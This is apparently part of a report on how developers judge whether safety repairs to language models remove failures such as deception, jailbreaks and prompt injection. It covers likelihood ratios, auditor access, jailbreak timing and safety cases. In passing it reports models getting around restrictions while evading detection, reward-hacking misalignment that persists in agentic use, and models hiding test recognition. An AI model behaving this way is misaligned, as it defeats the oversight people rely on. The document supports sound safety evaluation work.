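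### Repairs tested on problems they were not built for

An intervention that changed a model's general behaviour should also help on tests that its developer did not use to design it. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested this in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They had AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 develop training methods to reduce ten kinds of failure, including deception, jailbreaks and prompt injection, in open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters.

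The agents worked to raise scores on three to five benchmarks per failure. The share of the possible improvement on one benchmark is

(score after training − score before) / (1 − score before)

and the agents maximised the geometric mean of these shares, which is zero if even one benchmark fails to improve. This makes it harder to succeed by learning the quirks of a single test. When the agents had only one benchmark to optimise, the gains did not generalise.

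For all ten failures, the best-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The jailbreak benchmark contained an unfamiliar family of attacks, and the prompt-injection benchmark moved the test to an agent that uses tools. The researchers then ran Petri, an auditing program in which one language model invents scenarios and converses with the model under test. The repaired models did better than the originals on almost every failure and conversation length. The methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

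The researchers used the unseen benchmark to decide which methods to carry forward, so Petri is the cleanest of these tests. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 was both auditor and judge, so any consistent error in its judgements would affect the whole audit.

Chen and colleagues point out that a model may lie because it is under pressure or because someone tells it to, and that a repair for one need not help with the other. They therefore chose each unseen benchmark to involve the same mechanism as the training benchmarks in a different setting. This is a sensible way to define the inputs a repair should cover, but they identified the mechanism from the kind of behaviour, not from the model's internals. The results make narrow memorisation unlikely, but they are compatible with either removal or suppression across a wider range of inputs. For jailbreaks, where the agents' methods often edited the refusal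 signal, ablating that signal before and after the repair would help distinguish removal from suppression.

Some of the improvement may also have come from a general loss of ability. Scores on an instruction-following test fell for all ten repairs, including drops of 9.5 to 12 percentage points for five of them, one of which was the repair for prompt injection. A model that is worse at following instructions in general will also follow fewer planted ones. The study rejected methods that clearly damaged abilities, but its sample sizes meant this check would catch only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points.

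Anthropic says the study did not test whether the gains persist after extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, so these repairs could be as reversible as some of the unlearning was.

The study's most ambitious experiment provides less evidence of this kind. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 on about 2,400 examples. The resulting model had an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the released model. But the agent had spent some 60 hours raising the model's score on Petri audits of the same ten failures, so Petri could no longer serve as an independent test.

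## What should a developer conclude and decide from these results?

A developer who has run several of these tests has results that differ greatly in how much they reveal. To weigh a result, the developer can ask how much more likely it would be if the route had been removed than if it had survived. That quotient is called the likelihood ratio, and it updates the odds of removal:

odds after the test = odds before the test × P(result if removed) / P(result if not removed)

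For a probability p, the odds are p / (1 − p).

### An invented example

All the numbers in this example are invented. Before testing, a developer estimates a 30% chance (odds of 0.43) that a repair removed the route. The repaired model then does well on three tests. In the last, it relearns the failure as slowly as a matched control learns it. The control is an otherwise identical model that never had the failure.

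| Result | Probability if removed | Probability if not removed | Likelihood ratio | Estimate of removal afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate falls on the attacks used in training | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.06 | 31% |
| A strong adaptive attack fails | 0.90 | 0.15 | 6 | 73% |
| Relearning is as slow as in the matched control | 0.80 | 0.20 | 4 | 92% |

The drop in attack-success rate should hardly change a developer's estimate of whether the route was removed, because training against a set of attacks nearly always lowers their success rate, even if the route survives. Most developers would also have kept training until the rate fell. The failure of the adaptive attack is much more informative, because that attack would usually have succeeded if the route were still open.

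The probabilities in the third column matter most and are the easiest to set too low. A developer can estimate them by running each test on models whose route is known to be open, such as the unrepaired model or one built with a hidden weakness. The automated search by Nasr and colleagues failed on about nine of 29 tasks that human attackers solved, a miss rate of 0.31. Using 0.31 instead of 0.15, the failed attack would raise the estimate only to 57%. The 0.31 figure is a rough guide, because a search that covers many tasks is less likely to miss a route on all of them.

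The starting estimate matters too. The three ratios multiply to about 25, so a developer who started at 10% would finish at 74%.

### Shared blind spots and clear failures

Multiplying the ratios assumes that the tests are independent given whether the route survives. If it does survive, the adaptive attack misses it 15% of the time and the relearning test 20% of the time, so if the tests are independent, both would miss it 3% of the time.

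Tests that share a blind spot will miss the route together more often than independent tests would. Suppose that in a tenth of the cases where the route survives, it responds only to a cue that appears in neither test, as the models trained on insecure code responded to a Python template. Both tests will miss the route in those cases. If their separate miss rates stay at 15% and 20%, the chance that both miss a surviving route rises from 3% to about 10.6%. The final estimate then drops from 92% to 76%, only three points above the developer's 73% before the relearning test.

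More tests with the same blind spot would not help much. All of them would pass in that tenth of cases, so their combined likelihood ratio could not exceed 10. Starting from 30%, the estimate could not rise above 81%.

All behavioural tests share a blind spot in the model's ability to recognise tests, and they can share another when a single judge model scores all the results. The developer therefore gains most from adding a test that would go wrong for different reasons. OpenAI measures alignment with fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and adversarial auditing. Monitoring real use could reveal a cue the test writers never thought of, though it could miss one that users rarely supply.

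One clear failure can outweigh several passes, because such a failure is very rare when the route is gone, while passes are fairly common even when it survives. Suppose the developer next activates the suspected route by hand, and the model produces the harmful output. If the chance of this result is 2% when the route has been removed and 60% when it hasn't, the ratio is 1/30, and the estimated probability of removal falls from 92% to 27%, below where it started.

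But the failure has to be clear. Without a random perturbation for comparison, the tester might be unsure of the cause and raise the 2% to 30%, and the same result would then lower the estimate only to 84%.

### Which tests are open to whom

| | Developer | Auditor with the weights | Tester with only a chat interface |
|---|---|---|---|
| New fixed and adaptive attacks | Yes | Yes | Yes, on the product as a whole |
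| The same attacks on the unrepaired version | Yes | If the developer supplies it | If it is still on offer |
| Search of the training data for possible cues | Yes | If the developer supplies the data | No |
| Relearning and compression | Yes | Yes | No |
| Relearning in a matched control | Yes, but it may require training a new model | Rarely | No |
| Blocking or activating the route | Yes | Yes | No |
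| Records of real use | Yes | If the developer supplies them | No |

Someone with only a chat interface can prove that a failure still exists by producing it once and checking the output. They can also put an upper bound on the failure rate for a stated kind of input. But they can never conclude that the route has been removed, because when an attack fails, they can't tell whether the route is gone, the model detected the attack, or an outside filter blocked it. They also can't activate the route directly to see what it would do. The models that Jiang and colleagues built would probably have looked safe to such a tester. Customers who can fine-tune a hosted model can run a limited relearning test, but they still can't see the activations.

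An auditor with the weights can run most of the informative tests but may not know which cues to try. Without the training data, they would have little chance of guessing one such as the fishing trips. If the product surrounds the model with filters, the auditor may also be testing a version that users never see.

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to company statements quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, their access may go beyond the weights to include model checkpoints, source code, training and evaluation data, and monitoring systems, depending on what each assessment needs. Checkpoints from before and after a repair would allow the comparison that most outside audits lack. thezvi welcomes the programme but argues that it falls short of the employee-level access that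 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September.

Apollo will assess four claims about subversion, meaning covert work against the developer's intentions: that training did not encourage it, that strong tests do not elicit it, that models have not attempted it in internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. The value of a clean record in tests and internal use depends partly on the last claim, because both records might miss the same subversion if the reasoning behind it could go undetected.

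Apollo will publish its conclusions and limitations. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but may not ask it to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Readers may therefore learn what Apollo concluded but be unable to judge the likelihood ratios themselves.

### Why a lower rate is valuable in itself

A failure route causes harm only when an input activates it. Suppose a model receives a million ordinary requests a month, and a repair lowers its failure rate from 2% to 0.1%. Incidents fall from 20,000 to 1,000 a month, and that benefit is the same whether the repair removed the route or only taught the model to avoid it on the inputs people actually send.

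If the mix of requests stays stable, the benefit is also predictable. If requests are independent, chance would seldom move the monthly count outside a range of about 940 to 1,060. The developer can check the rate by reviewing a random sample of real conversations, without a theory of the model's internals. 1,000 incidents are also few enough for staff to read and look for what the remaining failures have in common.

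Requiring proof that a repair removed the failure route could leave users worse off, because that proof may never come. Researchers have recovered capabilities that many of the leading unlearning methods were supposed to have removed, and none of the experiments on models' internals described earlier could rule out every hidden route. A developer who rejected every repair that lacked such proof would leave users with 20,000 incidents a month while waiting for it.

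Partial protection can also deter attackers by making attacks take more work. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures this as the time an expert needs to find a universal jailbreak, an attack that works across a range of harmful requests. In 2025, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compared two leading systems released six months apart, using requests related to biological misuse. An expert broke the first in ten minutes with a publicly known weakness. The second took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new attack. AISI expects a novice would need far longer.

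AISI found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested, and the forbidden information they extracted was about as accurate as what a model without safeguards would give. In the first section's notation, h had barely changed, so the safeguards had made the route much harder to reach but had hardly weakened it. AISI still sees value in the delay because strong safeguards on the most capable systems can create an "adaptation buffer", a period in which governments and companies can prepare before misuse becomes easy.

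The 40-fold figure doesn't measure the effect of any one repair. The UK government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, describes the change as one "between model generations", but AISI says only that the systems were released six months apart. The systems may have come from different companies with different safeguards.

Protection also varied within systems. Davies (2025), an AISI researcher, reported in the talk *State of Jailbreaks* that jailbreaking took five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. A developer who quoted only the five-hour figure would be describing the best-defended part of the system. Davies also found open-weight models 15 times easier to break than closed ones.

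AISI's report covers models released up to October 2025, and attackers' methods have changed since then. In February 2026, AISI introduced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If a program does most of the searching, expert hours will be a less reliable measure of the resources an attack requires.

### When a lower rate stops being reassuring

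Attackers can share what they find. A seven-hour search is a serious obstacle for one person, but if a thousand people reuse the attack, the search time averages about 25 seconds per person. Sharing also changes the mix of inputs on which the low rate depends. Suppose someone publishes an attack that works 60% of the time, and 3% of the million monthly requests begin to copy it. Those copies cause 18,000 incidents and the other requests add about 970, which nearly cancels the improvement even though the repair is no weaker than before.

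A rate also gives every failure the same weight. Suppose two of the original 20,000 incidents would cause serious harm and the rest would only be embarrassing. A repair could prevent 19,000 of the embarrassing incidents and leave both serious ones. That outcome is quite likely if serious failures come from unusual requests missing from the training data.

Rare failures are also easy to miss before release. The researcher Joshua Clymer, quoted in *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases*, warns of problems that are too rare to appear in evaluations but common enough to occur in deployment. A failure that occurs once in 100,000 requests has about a 3% chance of appearing in a test of 3,000 questions, but would occur ten times on average in a million requests. If a single such failure could be catastrophic, a low average failure rate is weak evidence of safety.

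A low attack-success rate may also stop applying when the developer uses the model for a new kind of task. In Anthropic's reward-hacking experiment, for example, safety training that worked in chat left much of the misalignment in place when the model acted as an agent. A developer who measured a 0.1% rate in a chat product would have to measure again before giving the same model access to email or a company's servers.

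A more capable successor model raises a similar problem. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that it had taken an internal model offline because of misaligned behaviour, to build new safeguards. In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, the blogger thezvi accepts monitoring and fewer incidents as useful layers of defence. But he argues that if a model will get around its restrictions to finish a task, patching each incident leaves that tendency in place while models get better at escaping detection. His argument assumes that the incidents share a cause. A developer could check this with the tests for a load-bearing route, which would show whether blocking one internal process stops most of the incidents.

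### Making a safety case

Developers increasingly present such evidence in a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. AISI uses a similar definition that also covers training. The safety claim applies only to the given context, much as a claim that a failure route was removed applies only to the stated class of inputs.

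The evidence has to fit the claim. For the maintenance agent described earlier, a developer could cite the fixed rule to support a claim that planted text cannot change the urgency level. For a chat product, a developer might claim that current users will encounter at most 1,500 failures a month, that none will be severe, and that monitoring will detect a rise within a day. Measured rates can support the claim about the number of failures, but the claim about severity needs an analysis of what the worst failure could do, and the claim about detection needs a test of the monitoring. None of this would justify saying that the route is gone.

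Official guidance has begun to cover how to turn safeguard tests into such arguments. AISI proposed principles for evaluating misuse safeguards in February 2025 and published an example safety case for such safeguards that May. In October 2026, it assessed a safeguard for open-weight protein models that filters harmful material out of the training data. It found the filtering effective and selective, but not necessarily durable against fine-tuning. Reporting these properties separately is useful because they matter in different settings. For an open-weight model, the doubt about durability could determine whether the safety case holds.

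In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because each level of capability brings new complexity, which makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) said the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and again before external release.

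Several of the September guidelines address problems that can go unnoticed when the attack-success rate falls. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three* reports that developers should track whether models recognise tests and set thresholds that block further progress. Tracking recognition could expose a weakness shared by all the behavioural tests. But a model under pressure to meet a threshold might learn to stop mentioning tests while still recognising them. OpenAI also says automated graders should not see a model's reasoning, which reduces the pressure on the model to hide it.

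The guidelines also require monitors that catch a high share of known kinds of misaligned behaviour, according to 卜's article *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. A monitor designed for known kinds may miss the same unfamiliar failure as the tests, so developers should not count a lack of alerts and a low failure rate as two independent results. Under the guidelines, researchers are to look for the root cause of a serious incident with targeted ablation or resampling experiments. If they find it, they can repeat the experiment after the repair to see whether the same cause still produces the failure.

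*Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases* warns that asking people to build a safety case may encourage motivated reasoning. As 卜 explains, OpenAI's procedure guards against this by having someone from another team look for holes in the case, estimate the risk independently, and write a dissenting report. The training team has to respond, and each senior reviewer can veto the run.

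In the invented example, someone who disagrees would probably dispute the assumed probability that each test would miss a surviving route. If they argued for 0.40 instead of 0.15 for the adaptive attack, and 0.50 instead of 0.20 for relearning, the estimated probability of removal would drop from 92% to 62% without any new test results. The two teams could settle much of the disagreement by running both tests on models whose routes are known to be open and measuring how often each test misses them.

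How high the estimate has to be depends on what a mistake would cost. If releasing a model with a surviving route would cause a loss L, and delaying the release would cost D, release is the better choice when

(1 − p) × L < D

where p is the probability of removal. At 92%, release makes sense if the loss would be less than about 12 times the cost of delay. At 31%, the estimate after the static test alone, the loss would have to be less than about 1.5 times the cost of delay. The rule treats a surviving route as one fixed loss, so a developer who expects mostly minor failures should use the expected number of incidents instead.

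A developer also has to state in the safety case what would invalidate it. 卜 reports that OpenAI plans to pause all affected training runs when a new problem, such as a security flaw, could invalidate the case. If the developer claims to have removed a failure route, one verified failure through that route is such a problem. If the developer claims only that there will be at most 1,500 minor incidents a month, a published attack that begins to spread among users is a reason to pause, but one more minor incident is not.
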